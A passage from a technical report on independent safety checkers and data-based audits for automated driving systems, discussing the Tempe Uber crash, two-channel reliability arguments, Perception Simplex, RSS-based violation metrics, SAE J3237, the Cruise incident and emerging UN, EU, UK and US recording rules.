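The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of independence. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends looking at which failure conditions the sensors cover, and notes that multi-sensor perception is also a major source of complexity. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), using sensors with different physical principles can reduce their shared weaknesses but not eliminate them.

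Suppliers sometimes use "independent" to mean only that the hardware is separate. A patent granted in August 2025, *Independent safety monitoring of an automated driving system*, describes a safety monitor with its own processor and memory, which can keep running if the main computer crashes. But the monitor checks data from the main computer, which may include the list of detected objects.

Separate sensors can also fail together if they share power. *AVD* (2026) describes a remote-controlled wheelchair with a lidar and a motion sensor that respond to different disturbances. In one test only the motion sensor dropped out, but this does not establish that the two fail independently, because they share power and a main computer. The designers specified separate supplies for the computer and the motor, so that a surge of current into the motor cannot deprive the computer of power, but have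 not yet installed them.

Shared data logically limits what a checker can do. According to the formal analysis in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a sound checker may accept an observation only if every situation that could produce it is acceptable. Suppose the perception software produces the same empty object list for an empty road and for a road with a cyclist it has missed. A sound checker would have to reject every empty list, and the car would never drive. A usable checker therefore accepts the list even when the software has missed a cyclist. Better proofs can't help the checker tell the two roads apart, but another observation can, such as a lidar reflection from the cyclist.

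A checker is easier to verify if its decisions aren't made by machine learning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a monitor that uses machine learning in a sensor component but not in its guards, which detect when the vehicle is leaving its permitted envelope. Learned guards might be impossible to verify. However, the learned sensor component can share the ADS's training errors.

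### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental ADS hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The ADS detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Its software switched her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it located her partly in the SUV's path and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber's design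 allowed.

The software then suppressed its response for one second, as Uber had designed it to. After that it sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown, but still did not brake hard. The safety driver, who the NTSB found had been distracted by a phone, looked up about a second before impact. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, with their own sensors and software, but both switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the Volvo and ADS radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

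Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the simulated SUV avoided her in 17 of the variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results are probably optimistic. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and the SUV was travelling slightly above 43 mph, the upper limit of the system's range for pedestrians. The system could reduce speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, so a car travelling at 43 mph would slow only to 15 mph. But even an impact at 15 mph would have been much less severe than one at 39 mph.

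The Volvo system's warning would have come a second before Uber's perception software first placed the woman in the SUV's path, but its automatic braking would have started slightly after then. If the driver had missed the warning, the system's main advantage would have been that it could brake hard. A checker using Uber's object data might have braked about as effectively if its designers had allowed it to brake as hard. To use the four seconds before Uber's software placed her in the path, that checker would have needed to track her position itself instead of relying on Uber's predictions.

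When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left the Volvo systems on. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies had agreed when each system would take priority. These changes let both systems run together, but the priority rules were a new shared part, and a fault in them could block both systems.

### A channel that may be perfect

Some situations are hard for both a planner and its checker, so the two can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 dangerous situations. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million. Now suppose 1 percent of the situations are hard, and each system fails in a tenth of those and never in the others. Each still fails once in 1,000 situations, but both fail together once in 10,000, even if their failures within the hard situations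 are unrelated.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which a similar multiplication is valid. The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so assessors required only that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). The second system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it may have no design faults.

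Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Instead of its failure rate, they use the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. Both channels can fail together only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
2. Whether the simple channel is imperfect is a fixed property of its design. Once the two probabilities are known, a failure of the complex channel on one demand therefore gives no further information about it.
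3. In the worst case, an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

The probability that both channels fail on a demand is therefore at most the product of the probability that the complex channel fails and the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

For a car, a demand could be any situation in which it must brake or steer to avoid a crash. If the planner fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the checker is flawed, the bound on the probability that both fail on the same demand is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. This is an average over the uncertainty about the checker. The two never fail together if the checker is perfect, but if it is flawed, every car in the fleet has the flaw and they may fail together once in 10,000 demands.

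Assessors also do not know the two probabilities exactly. Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule from related work for combining such uncertain claims, which is to multiply the claimed probabilities and add the doubts about them. An assessor might be 95 percent confident in the planner's figure and 90 percent in the checker's. The doubts of 5 and 10 percent add up to 15, so the assessor can be at least 85 percent confident in the combined bound of one in a million.

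Shared perception changes the result considerably. If a tenth of the planner's failures come from perception errors that the checker shares, both fail together at least once in 100,000 demands, however good the checker's code is. With the planner's other failures included, the bound on joint failure is about 10.9 in a million demands. Cutting the chance of a flaw in the checker from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would lower the bound only to 10.1 in a million. Halving the shared perception errors, with the planner's overall failure rate unchanged, would lower it to about 6 in a million.

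Littlewood and Rushby allow for common causes by adding a term, *C*, for the probability that some fault defeats both channels. They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value, which is also the limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about common-cause faults. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the total probability of failure is about two in 100,000. Half of that comes from *C*, which improving either channel does not reduce.

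One example of a common cause is a fuel problem on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used the one it rated healthier, but that one could not send its commands. Another device monitored the fuel level separately, but the warning computer suppressed its low-fuel alarm unless both pump computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The separate measurement did not help because the alarm depended on the same mistaken assessment of the pump computers' health.

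Perfection is also a hard standard for a car to meet, because it applies to the whole channel, including the sensors and the choice of what to check. The checker in Certified Control, for example, can miss a thin pole, so it is certainly imperfect as a general collision checker, and the bound is then no better than the planner's own failure rate. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the argument to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", but a checker with a known blind spot may not meet that standard either. Engineers can narrow the claim to situations the checker handles reliably, or measure how many of the planner's failures it catches.

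The calculation also covers only failures to act. Either channel can trigger an unnecessary shutdown by itself, so adding a second channel can increase false interventions.

### Checkers with their own perception

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the checker its own software for detecting obstacles in lidar data, without machine learning. The paper describes no second lidar, so a sensor fault could still cause both the ADS and the checker to fail.

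A lidar sends out a column of beams at different angles. Starting with the lowest beam, the software calculates the slope between neighbouring reflections. On a flat road, the slope is close to zero. If it changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, the software treats the upper point as part of an obstacle. The geometry is simple enough for Bansal and colleagues to prove how tall an obstacle must be for the software to detect it at a given distance.

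The checker then compares its obstacles with those detected by the ADS, in this case Baidu's Apollo. If one is missing from the ADS's list and the car could hit it before stopping, the checker brakes. To guarantee that it can stop in time for a stationary obstacle, the car must stay below

v = √((bL)² + 2bD) − bL

where b is the braking rate, L is the computing delay and D is the distance available for stopping. In the simulated car, b was 7.5 m/s² and L was 0.01 seconds. For an obstacle 0.75 metres tall, the limit was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The measured worst-case delays add up to 0.048 seconds, but using that figure would lower the limit only to about 17.4 m/s.

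Bansal and colleagues tested the detection software on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of the 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the method to apply and posed a risk of collision. The automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the software had missed none of them, because 153 had inaccurate labels and the software had split its detections of the other 10 in two.

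This is encouraging, but the same object appears in many successive frames, so the effective sample is much smaller than 7,565. Even if all 7,565 cases were independent and none were missed, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,500, at 95 percent confidence.

They also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle, at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and distances from 10 to 100 metres. In a third of the runs, they removed the obstacle from the ADS's list. In those runs, the car with the checker crashed below the speed limit only when braking from the first moment could not have prevented it. Above the limit, it crashed more often than a car that braked from the first moment.

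Bad weather restricts the guarantee by shortening the lidar's range. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres in clear air, so haze would reduce it to 10 metres and impose a speed limit of about 12 m/s. Dense fog would reduce it to one metre. The lowest beam normally reaches the road 3.9 metres away, so the software would not have the ground point it starts from.

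The guarantee also does not cover false alarms or vehicles moving towards the car. The checker does not intervene when the ADS detects an obstacle but responds badly to it. Bansal and colleagues list the Tempe crash among the cases that motivated their work, but Uber's ADS tracked the woman until impact, so Perception Simplex would probably not have braked for her. A checker that tested the ADS's planned path against obstacles the checker had detected itself might have braked, but it would also have braked in some cases where the ADS had good reason to continue.

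Others have extended the approach. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies it to air taxis. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) runs several AI perception models in parallel and excludes those that are inconsistent with the rest. This can catch an error in one model, but not an error that all of them share. The design also has a separate fallback perception path with its own monitor.

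### When a better driver makes the checker worse

Engineers can measure an imperfect checker's coverage, the share of impending crashes it prevents. If a planner would crash once in 100,000 km without a checker, and the checker prevents 90 percent of those crashes, the car should crash once in a million kilometres. Switching to a planner that would crash half as often may not halve the car's crash rate, because the checker may prevent a different share of the new planner's crashes.

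That assumption can be wrong, because coverage depends on the kinds of mistake the planner makes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this in the driving simulator CARLA (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, SAFECOMP, 2022). They trained one neural network to do the whole driving task and saved it at five stages of training. The checker, which they call a safety monitor, used no machine learning and had its own lidar. It estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to one.

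Terrosi and colleagues prepared 2,400 trips, combining 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random variations. Without the monitor, each version of the driver made every trip until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation.

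With the default traffic of 15 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians, they found:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the driver's crash rate without the monitor fell by 42 percent, but the rate with the monitor rose slightly. The rise could be chance, but the same pattern appeared at all four traffic levels. The pattern was clearest with twice as many vehicles. In 100 km, the stage-2 driver would have crashed 69 times, and the monitor would have prevented 52 of those crashes, leaving 17. The stage-5 driver would have crashed 51 times, and the monitor would have prevented 31, leaving 20. The extra training mostly eliminated crashes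 that the monitor could prevent, and it added a few that the monitor could not.

Averaged over the four traffic levels, the car with the monitor crashed 0.154 times per kilometre at stage 2 and 0.174 times at stage 5. A prediction for stage 5 based on the coverage measured at stage 2 would have been 0.107, which is 39 percent too low.

The numbers do not apply to real cars. Even the best version of this driver crashed about once every three and a half kilometres, and all five versions came from one training process. The monitor also raised false alerts in 0.4 to 1 percent of the moments when no action was needed. At ten checks a second, a rate of 0.5 percent would produce about 180 false alerts an hour, but in the simulation these could not trigger the brakes or cause crashes. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen and do not estimate how common it is.

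Hobbs and colleagues are right that engineers do not have to verify a safety mechanism's code again when the main controller changes, but they do have to measure the mechanism's coverage again. A developer who releases new driving software every month would have to test the planner and checker together every month. These tests would take longer as the planner improves, because there would be fewer failures from which to estimate coverage.

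Developers could also weaken a checker by using its alerts to train the driver, a possibility that Terrosi and colleagues leave to future work. The driver would learn to avoid the situations the checker detects, so the checker would miss a larger share of the driver's remaining mistakes. Keeping the alerts out of training would avoid this, but developers would lose a useful source of examples.

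## Auditing from the vehicle's recorded data

An automated vehicle records much of its sensor and software output while it drives. In a log-based audit, an analyst runs the envelope test on that record after the trip. The calculation is the same as on board, but the analyst has days instead of milliseconds to do it and can see what happened after each moment tested.

### From the log to a set of tracks

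The analyst first chooses which fields of the log to use. These fields must include the position, speed and size of the ego vehicle and every nearby road user. Size matters because logs often store the position of a vehicle's centre. If two cars 4.5 metres long have their centres 42 metres apart, the gap between their bumpers is 37.5 metres.

The analyst also needs a lane map, to tell which cars were in the ego vehicle's lane, and the time the sensors took each measurement, which may be earlier than the time the computer stored it. With a field showing whether the ADS was on, the analyst can exclude human driving from the results. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2022), has specified a minimum set of data for analysing how road users interact. The data is intended for monitoring after the event, so that investigators can find near misses and learn from them.

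Next, the analyst joins the separate detections of each road user into a track. Perception software may lose a car behind a lorry and treat it as a new object when it reappears. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. An analyst with the log could join those positions and calculate how fast she was crossing the road.

### Three measures of a violation

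With the tracks complete, the analyst can compute the envelope at each moment and compare it with the measured gap. Weast, in *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance*, gives formulas for three measures based on RSS. Here d is a measured distance and D is the distance that RSS requires:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Raw violation, V | 1 if d < D both longitudinally and laterally, otherwise 0 |
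| Minimum safe distance violation (MSDV) | 1 if V = 1 and the ego vehicle caused the situation, otherwise 0 |
| Proper response action (PRA) | 1 if V = 1 and the ego vehicle's acceleration is outside the acceptable range in either direction, otherwise 0 |
| Minimum safe distance factor (MSDF) | d/D, calculated separately for each direction |

The raw violation is an intermediate step in calculating the first measure, MSDV. The name of the second measure, PRA, is confusing because Weast's definition describes a correct response by the ego vehicle, but the formula gives 1 when the response is wrong. A reader who knows only the definition would take a high PRA count as a good result.

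The third measure, MSDF, shows how large a violation is. A 30-metre gap scores 0.74 (30/40.4) if the ego vehicle is assumed to brake at 4 m/s², and 1.36 (30/22.0) if it is assumed to brake at 6 m/s². The score therefore means little unless the auditor publishes the assumptions with it.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 42 metres behind a lead car, both are travelling at 20 m/s, and the analyst uses the values that give the 40.4-metre envelope. The ego vehicle speeds up by 1 m/s over one second, then brakes at 2 m/s². The lead car keeps a constant speed.

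| Time | Ego speed | Gap | Envelope | MSDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 20.0 m/s | 42.0 m | 40.4 m | 1.04 |
| 0.3 s | 20.3 m/s | 42.0 m | 42.1 m | 0.996 |
| 1.0 s | 21.0 m/s | 41.5 m | 46.3 m | 0.90 |
| 1.5 s | 20.0 m/s | 41.3 m | 40.4 m | 1.02 |

The gap hardly changes, but the envelope grows by almost six metres because the ego vehicle would need more room to stop. The violation lasts from about 0.3 to 1.4 seconds. The ego vehicle caused it by accelerating, so MSDV is 1.

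RSS gives the ego vehicle half a second to respond, so the vehicle should have been braking at 4 m/s² or harder from about the 0.8-second mark. It was still accelerating then, and later braked at only half the required rate. PRA is therefore 1 until the gap is long enough again. An engineer might consider this a minor lapse, because the gap never fell below 90 percent of the requirement and gentle braking restored the required gap in less than half a second.

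### Who caused the violation

The cause is obvious in that example because nobody else did anything. Weast's formula requires the violation to have "originated" with the ego vehicle but does not define how to decide where a violation originated. Suppose the cars are 41 metres apart at 20 m/s and the lead car slows to 19 m/s. The envelope grows to 42.8 metres, so the ego vehicle is now too close even though it has not changed its speed. Under RSS it has done nothing wrong as long as it responds properly. A stricter auditor might object that it had only 0.6 metres to spare before the lead car slowed.

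Cut-ins raise the same question, and a developer has an interest in attributing doubtful cases to other drivers. Publishing the raw violations alongside MSDV would show how many cases the auditor excluded.

The log also has to show which distance became too short last. Hekmatnejad and colleagues often could not tell, because both distances became too short between the same two samples. More frequent sampling reduces the problem. A car at 20 m/s travels ten metres between readings taken twice a second, and two metres if they are taken ten times a second. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that in March 2026 a UN working group chose ten readings a second over two for its next rules on crash recorders, although industry representatives objected to the burden.

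### What SAE J3237 standardises

Auditors can compare their results only if they define their measures in the same way. SAE International's recommended practice J3237, issued in August 2025, provides common definitions for driving performance metrics. It describes each metric's characteristics and use, and cites research linking the metric to safety outcomes where it exists. SAE chose the metrics after reviewing the literature and does not claim that the set is complete.

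J3237 does not recommend values for the assumptions and thresholds in the metrics. SAE expects these to come from regulation, industry practice or research, and until then whoever applies the metrics must choose them. Two auditors could therefore use the same definition and still score the same gap differently. J3237 also does not specify how to apply the metrics, because that depends on the vehicle and where it drives.

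The document covers normal driving and excludes the fallback after a failure, so a vehicle could score well on every metric and still stop in a dangerous place when its sensors fail.

### Testing against the Highway Code

An auditor can also derive an envelope from the rules for human drivers. Harper, Chance and colleagues translated parts of the UK Highway Code into assertions, logical statements that a computer can mark as pass or fail (*Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, 2021). They stored vehicle movements in a database that can do geometric calculations, so a query could test, for example, whether a car's outline overlapped the oncoming lane.

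The translation takes work because the Code relies on the reader's common sense. A single rule may need five to ten assertions. For example, the Code tells drivers to make sure the road is "sufficiently clear ahead" before overtaking. To turn this into a distance, Harper and colleagues had to model the whole manoeuvre, from pulling out to cutting back in. They did not attempt clauses about a driver's thinking, such as the advice not to assume that you can simply follow an overtaking car. Testing these would require the ADS to report its reasoning.

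They tried the overtaking assertion in a simulator, on a straight stretch of road in Bristol. In three runs, the automated car followed the same path around a parked vehicle at 25 mph while an oncoming car, also at 25 mph, started from different distances. They checked the logs afterwards. Because an outside tester may not know how briskly an ADS intends to overtake, they compared each distance with the requirements for three driving styles:

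| What happened | Distance to oncoming car at the start | Relaxed style | Nominal style | Aggressive style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe overtaking | 76.43 m | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Near miss | 58.33 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Collision | 35.63 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The nominal style matches what the car did and gives a sensible result in all three runs. The aggressive style requires only 40.02 metres, so it passes a run in which the cars came within a metre of each other. The relaxed style fails even the safe run. An auditor who guesses the car's intention wrongly can therefore reach the wrong verdict even if the recorded data is perfect.

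Harper and colleagues also tested a different set of assertions as the kind of continuous monitor that could run on board. They had no roadworthy ADS, so they used public video from a car with a human driver. In the video, the driver began to overtake on a road with a 60 mph limit, then pulled back in after an oncoming car appeared from behind a dip and a bend.

In this experiment, each car had a "danger space" ahead of it, as wide as the car and as long as its stopping distance. The paper's formula gives a stopping distance of about 71 metres at 60 mph, so the spaces of two oncoming cars at that speed overlap when the cars are less than about 143 metres apart. One assertion required the spaces not to overlap, and two others required each car to stay out of the other's space. All three failed at the same moment because the oncoming car was already close when it came into view. This happened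 about six seconds into the manoeuvre, so a single check at the start would have missed the danger.

Harper and colleagues roughly estimated distances from the width of each vehicle in the image. The video contained no speeds, so they assumed that everyone was driving at the speed limit. Light rain and the small image of the oncoming car also made the result switch back to "pass" for a few frames before settling on "fail", so an auditor who simply counted violations would have counted one event twice.

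### Hindsight, time and harmless mistakes

An auditor can correct that kind of flicker by looking at the frames before and after it. An on-board monitor has only the earlier frames and must decide before the next ones arrive whether to brake. The auditor can also measure the overtaking style instead of guessing it, because the log of the completed manoeuvre records how sharply the car pulled out and how closely it passed.

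Some rules can be tested only from recorded data. For example, the checker needs data from after the signal to tell whether a car that signalled for a motorway exit took it. Harper and colleagues call this kind of assertion a post-condition.

The second advantage is that an analyst has more time, and can spend an hour on a few seconds of driving, repeat the calculation for dry and wet roads, or compute reachable sets that would take too long on board. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) describes off-board software that uses reachable sets to decide which objects matter to the car's driving task.

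An off-board false alarm cannot make a car brake, so Topan and colleagues recommend setting the software to flag too many events rather than too few, and having people sort the real failures from the harmless cases. They describe NVIDIA's own tools but give no error rates. The work of reviewing every alarm grows with the fleet. If 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and the software raises one false alarm per hour of driving, reviewers face 10,000 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, that is 333 hours of work a day, or more than 40 full-time reviewers. The operator of a large fleet would probably have to review a random sample or only the worst violations.

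Engineers can use the same review to assess an on-board checker, by looking for dangerous moments when it did nothing and harmless ones when it braked. They can also feed recorded sensor data to a new version of the software. Topan and colleagues consider this sufficient for finding needless braking, because the braking command itself is the failure. Replaying the data this way cannot show whether a different manoeuvre would have avoided a crash, because the recorded cars do not react to the new software. Engineers need an interactive simulation for that, and they have to check how closely it matches real driving.

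### When the log repeats the car's mistake

All of this assumes that the log is accurate. Suppose the envelope is 40.4 metres and the real gap is 38 metres, but the car's perception software measures 45. The on-board checker compares 45 with 40.4 and accepts the gap. The car logs the gap as 45 metres, so an auditor who later repeats the comparison also accepts it. The recorded MSDF is 1.11, but the true value is 0.94.

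More computing time and better formulas do not correct errors in the recorded data. An auditor from a different organisation, using different software, still depends on the car's own observations, so its agreement with the on-board checker is weak evidence that either is right.

An auditor can find some of these errors in hindsight. If the measured gap drops from 45 to 38 metres in a tenth of a second, the cars would have had to approach each other at 70 m/s, so at least one measurement is wrong. But if a badly calibrated camera overestimated every distance by 18 percent, the track would be smooth and nothing in it would look suspicious. A road user whom the software never detected has no track to check.

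A better remedy is to keep the raw camera, lidar and radar data and analyse it again with other software or human labellers. The second analysis can use later images, in which a car that was far away is closer and easier to measure. This can correct errors made by the perception software, but not those caused by a blocked or miscalibrated sensor. New labels can also be wrong, and Topan and colleagues warn that a systematic error in automatic lane labels can bias the final safety result. Raw data takes up far more space than a list of objects, so a company that keeps only the list saves money but makes its perception errors much harder to find.

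### Who controls the log

The developer usually owns the recorder, decides which data to keep and selects what to hand over. Even an auditor who chooses all the parameters can reach only the conclusions that the selected data allows. Cryptographic signatures like those in Certified Control would reveal altered readings, but not missing ones. Detecting missing readings would also require giving each record a serial number and having the auditor choose which trips to examine.

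A crash in San Francisco showed how much the selection matters. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

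Cruise met regulators the next day. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, the video Cruise showed department officials ended when the car first stopped, and they learned of the dragging from another agency. The department received the full recording later that month and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, gave a different account in January 2024. It concluded that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly. Staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it. Cruise also left it out of a written report to NHTSA. In November 2024 the company admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

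Cruise had the evidence from the start, so the regulators' problem was getting access to it. An envelope audit might also have missed the dragging, because the woman was already under the car. The attempt to pull over also resembles the fallback manoeuvres that J3237 excludes. An investigator needed the video from after the first stop to find out what happened.

### What companies must record and report

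The most detailed new rules come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations also apply in many countries outside Europe. UN News (2026) reports that the rules on ADS approved in June 2026 require manufacturers to continuously monitor and report on their vehicles' performance on the road. Manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences" and equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

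The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The UN notified the treaty's member countries of it on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. According to a meeting record in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests.

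TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares the required recorder to an aircraft's black box. Documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs show that it must store the times of events such as switching the ADS on or off, leaving the ODD and starting a fallback response. It must also store continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a trigger such as a collision, along with images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. Under UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data must be easy to retrieve through an interface that follows a public standard.

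This data may be enough to calculate the envelope just before a crash, but it may not show who caused the violation. If the ego vehicle had been following at 30 metres for a minute, the images would begin long after the gap became too short.

Near misses are a bigger omission. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a November 2025 proposal by the European Commission for a recording trigger based on time-to-collision. By March 2026 the UN working group was still trying to clarify what a near miss is and how recording one would contribute to safety. Even a time-to-collision trigger would miss many envelope violations. Two cars travelling 30 metres apart at the same speed have no time-to-collision because the gap between them isn't closing, but that gap is more than ten metres shorter than the 40.4-metre envelope.

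Envelope data could still enter the UN system through manufacturers' regular reports. The topics in another working paper, UNECE's *ADS*, include templates for these reports and safety performance indicators, measures a company tracks to see whether its safety case still holds. A manufacturer could choose the rate of envelope violations as an indicator, but it would then also choose the braking and response times used to define a violation.

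*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has set the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and its current version dates from March 2026. It too requires vehicles to record specified events rather than a continuous series of distances to other road users, and it requires manufacturers to report safety-critical occurrences.

In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, Perren, Balcombe and colleagues (2022) proposed a monitoring scheme to Britain's Department for Transport, initially for driverless shuttles travelling at up to 20 mph. Manufacturers would collect leading measures, which may give early warning of danger, and lagging measures, such as collisions. They would report injuries immediately and other data at regular intervals. The scheme includes additional ways of detecting events because a vehicle's own event recording has limits. A company that misled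 the regulator by withholding data could face criminal prosecution.

TRL's *Minimum Dataset Specification*, which accompanies the proposal, covers measures similar to those in a safety envelope, including the difference between the available space and the stopping distance. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 later let British authorities demand information from companies and made it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information. The Act leaves the detailed data requirements to further regulations, so it does not itself require envelope data.

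In the United States, NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 driver-assistance system. A company whose cars routinely follow too closely currently has no violations to report until one of them crashes. In March, NHTSA (2026) proposed to continue this reporting for three years, with fewer requirements and more focus on safety-critical information, and it has since asked the Office of Management and Budget for approval. NHTSA has also invited comments on the draft UN rules, including how they might relate to future American ones.

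## Measuring from outside the vehicle

An investigator using a company's log depends on what the car detected and what the company hands over. A roadside camera avoids both limits. According to *Sensitivity of Automated Vehicle Operational Safety Assessment (OSA) Metrics*, safety-envelope measures can be computed from roadside video alone, without data from the vehicle's sensors or a radio link to it. But the observer has to work out from the video the positions and speeds that a log would have contained.

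### From images to positions and speeds

A camera records the direction of an object but not its distance. To find the distance, the observer can assume that the road is flat and survey a few points visible in the image, such as the ends of lane markings. Software can then convert any point on the road in the image into a position on a map. A detection program finds the vehicles in each frame, and a tracking program links each vehicle's detections over time.

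The conversion is correct only for points on the road, and most of a vehicle is above the road. Suppose the camera is 9 metres up and a car is 40 metres away, with its middle 0.75 metres above the ground. The line of sight through the car's middle meets the road at 43.6 metres, so the software places the car 3.6 metres too far away. For a lorry at the same distance whose middle is 2 metres up, the error is 11.4 metres. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) describes software that reduces this error by predicting the outline of the vehicle's base on the road and using the centre of that outline. In tests on synthetic and real images, this was clearly more accurate than using the centre of the box that a detection program draws around the vehicle.

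Lidar measures distance directly, so it does not need the flat-road assumption, but a lidar on a pole still cannot detect a car hidden behind a lorry. A drone overhead has a better view and much less of the perspective problem, but its battery limits how long it can fly.

On an instrumented test track, engineers can fit every vehicle with a precise satellite receiver and control the surrounding traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, includes field tests at Mcity, the University of Michigan's track. But engineers need the automated vehicle at the track, and if it is a robotaxi that is not on sale, they usually need the developer's agreement.

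Cameras and most lidars do not measure speed, so the software calculates it from changes in position. If each position may be wrong by 10 centimetres, two positions a tenth of a second apart can give a speed error of 2 m/s. Using positions a full second apart cuts the maximum error to 0.2 m/s. But a car braking at 4 m/s² slows by 4 m/s in that second, and the average speed does not show when it began to brake.

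Once the software has the positions and speeds, the rest of the calculation is the same as in a log-based audit.

### The intersection in Anthem

The Institute of Automated Mobility (IAM), an Arizona research organisation, has developed this method at the intersection of Daisy Mountain Drive and Gavilan Peak Parkway in Anthem. The IAM's *Operational Safety Assessment Metrics for ADS-Equipped Vehicles* dates the project's start to August 2019. The team began with software that tracks vehicles in camera images, later added a lidar version, and then planned to combine the two.

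*Infrastructure-Based Sensor Data Capture Systems for Measurement of Operational Safety Assessment*, by Altekar, Como and colleagues, describes the equipment. Traffic cameras and lidar observe the vehicles, the signal controller reports when each light changes, and roadside radio units can exchange messages with suitably equipped cars. A fibre-optic cable carries the data to the county's traffic management centre. The signal data is useful because a short gap in a queue moving off at a green light means something different from the same gap at full speed.

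To find out how accurate such measurements are, Como compared them with a reference. The team fitted a Jeep Wrangler with a satellite receiver accurate to 10 centimetres and scanned the car with a laser to record its exact size and the position of the receiver. A drone then filmed the Jeep driving through the intersection, and tracking software estimated its motion from the video. These were the average errors in four runs:

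| Quantity | Average error, lowest to highest run |
|---|---|
| Position, first axis | 3 to 11 cm |
| Position, second axis | 11 to 20 cm |
| Speed | 0.21 to 0.44 m/s |
| Acceleration | 0.4 to 1.2 m/s² |
| Vehicle length | 28 to 62 cm |
| Vehicle width | 27 to 32 cm |

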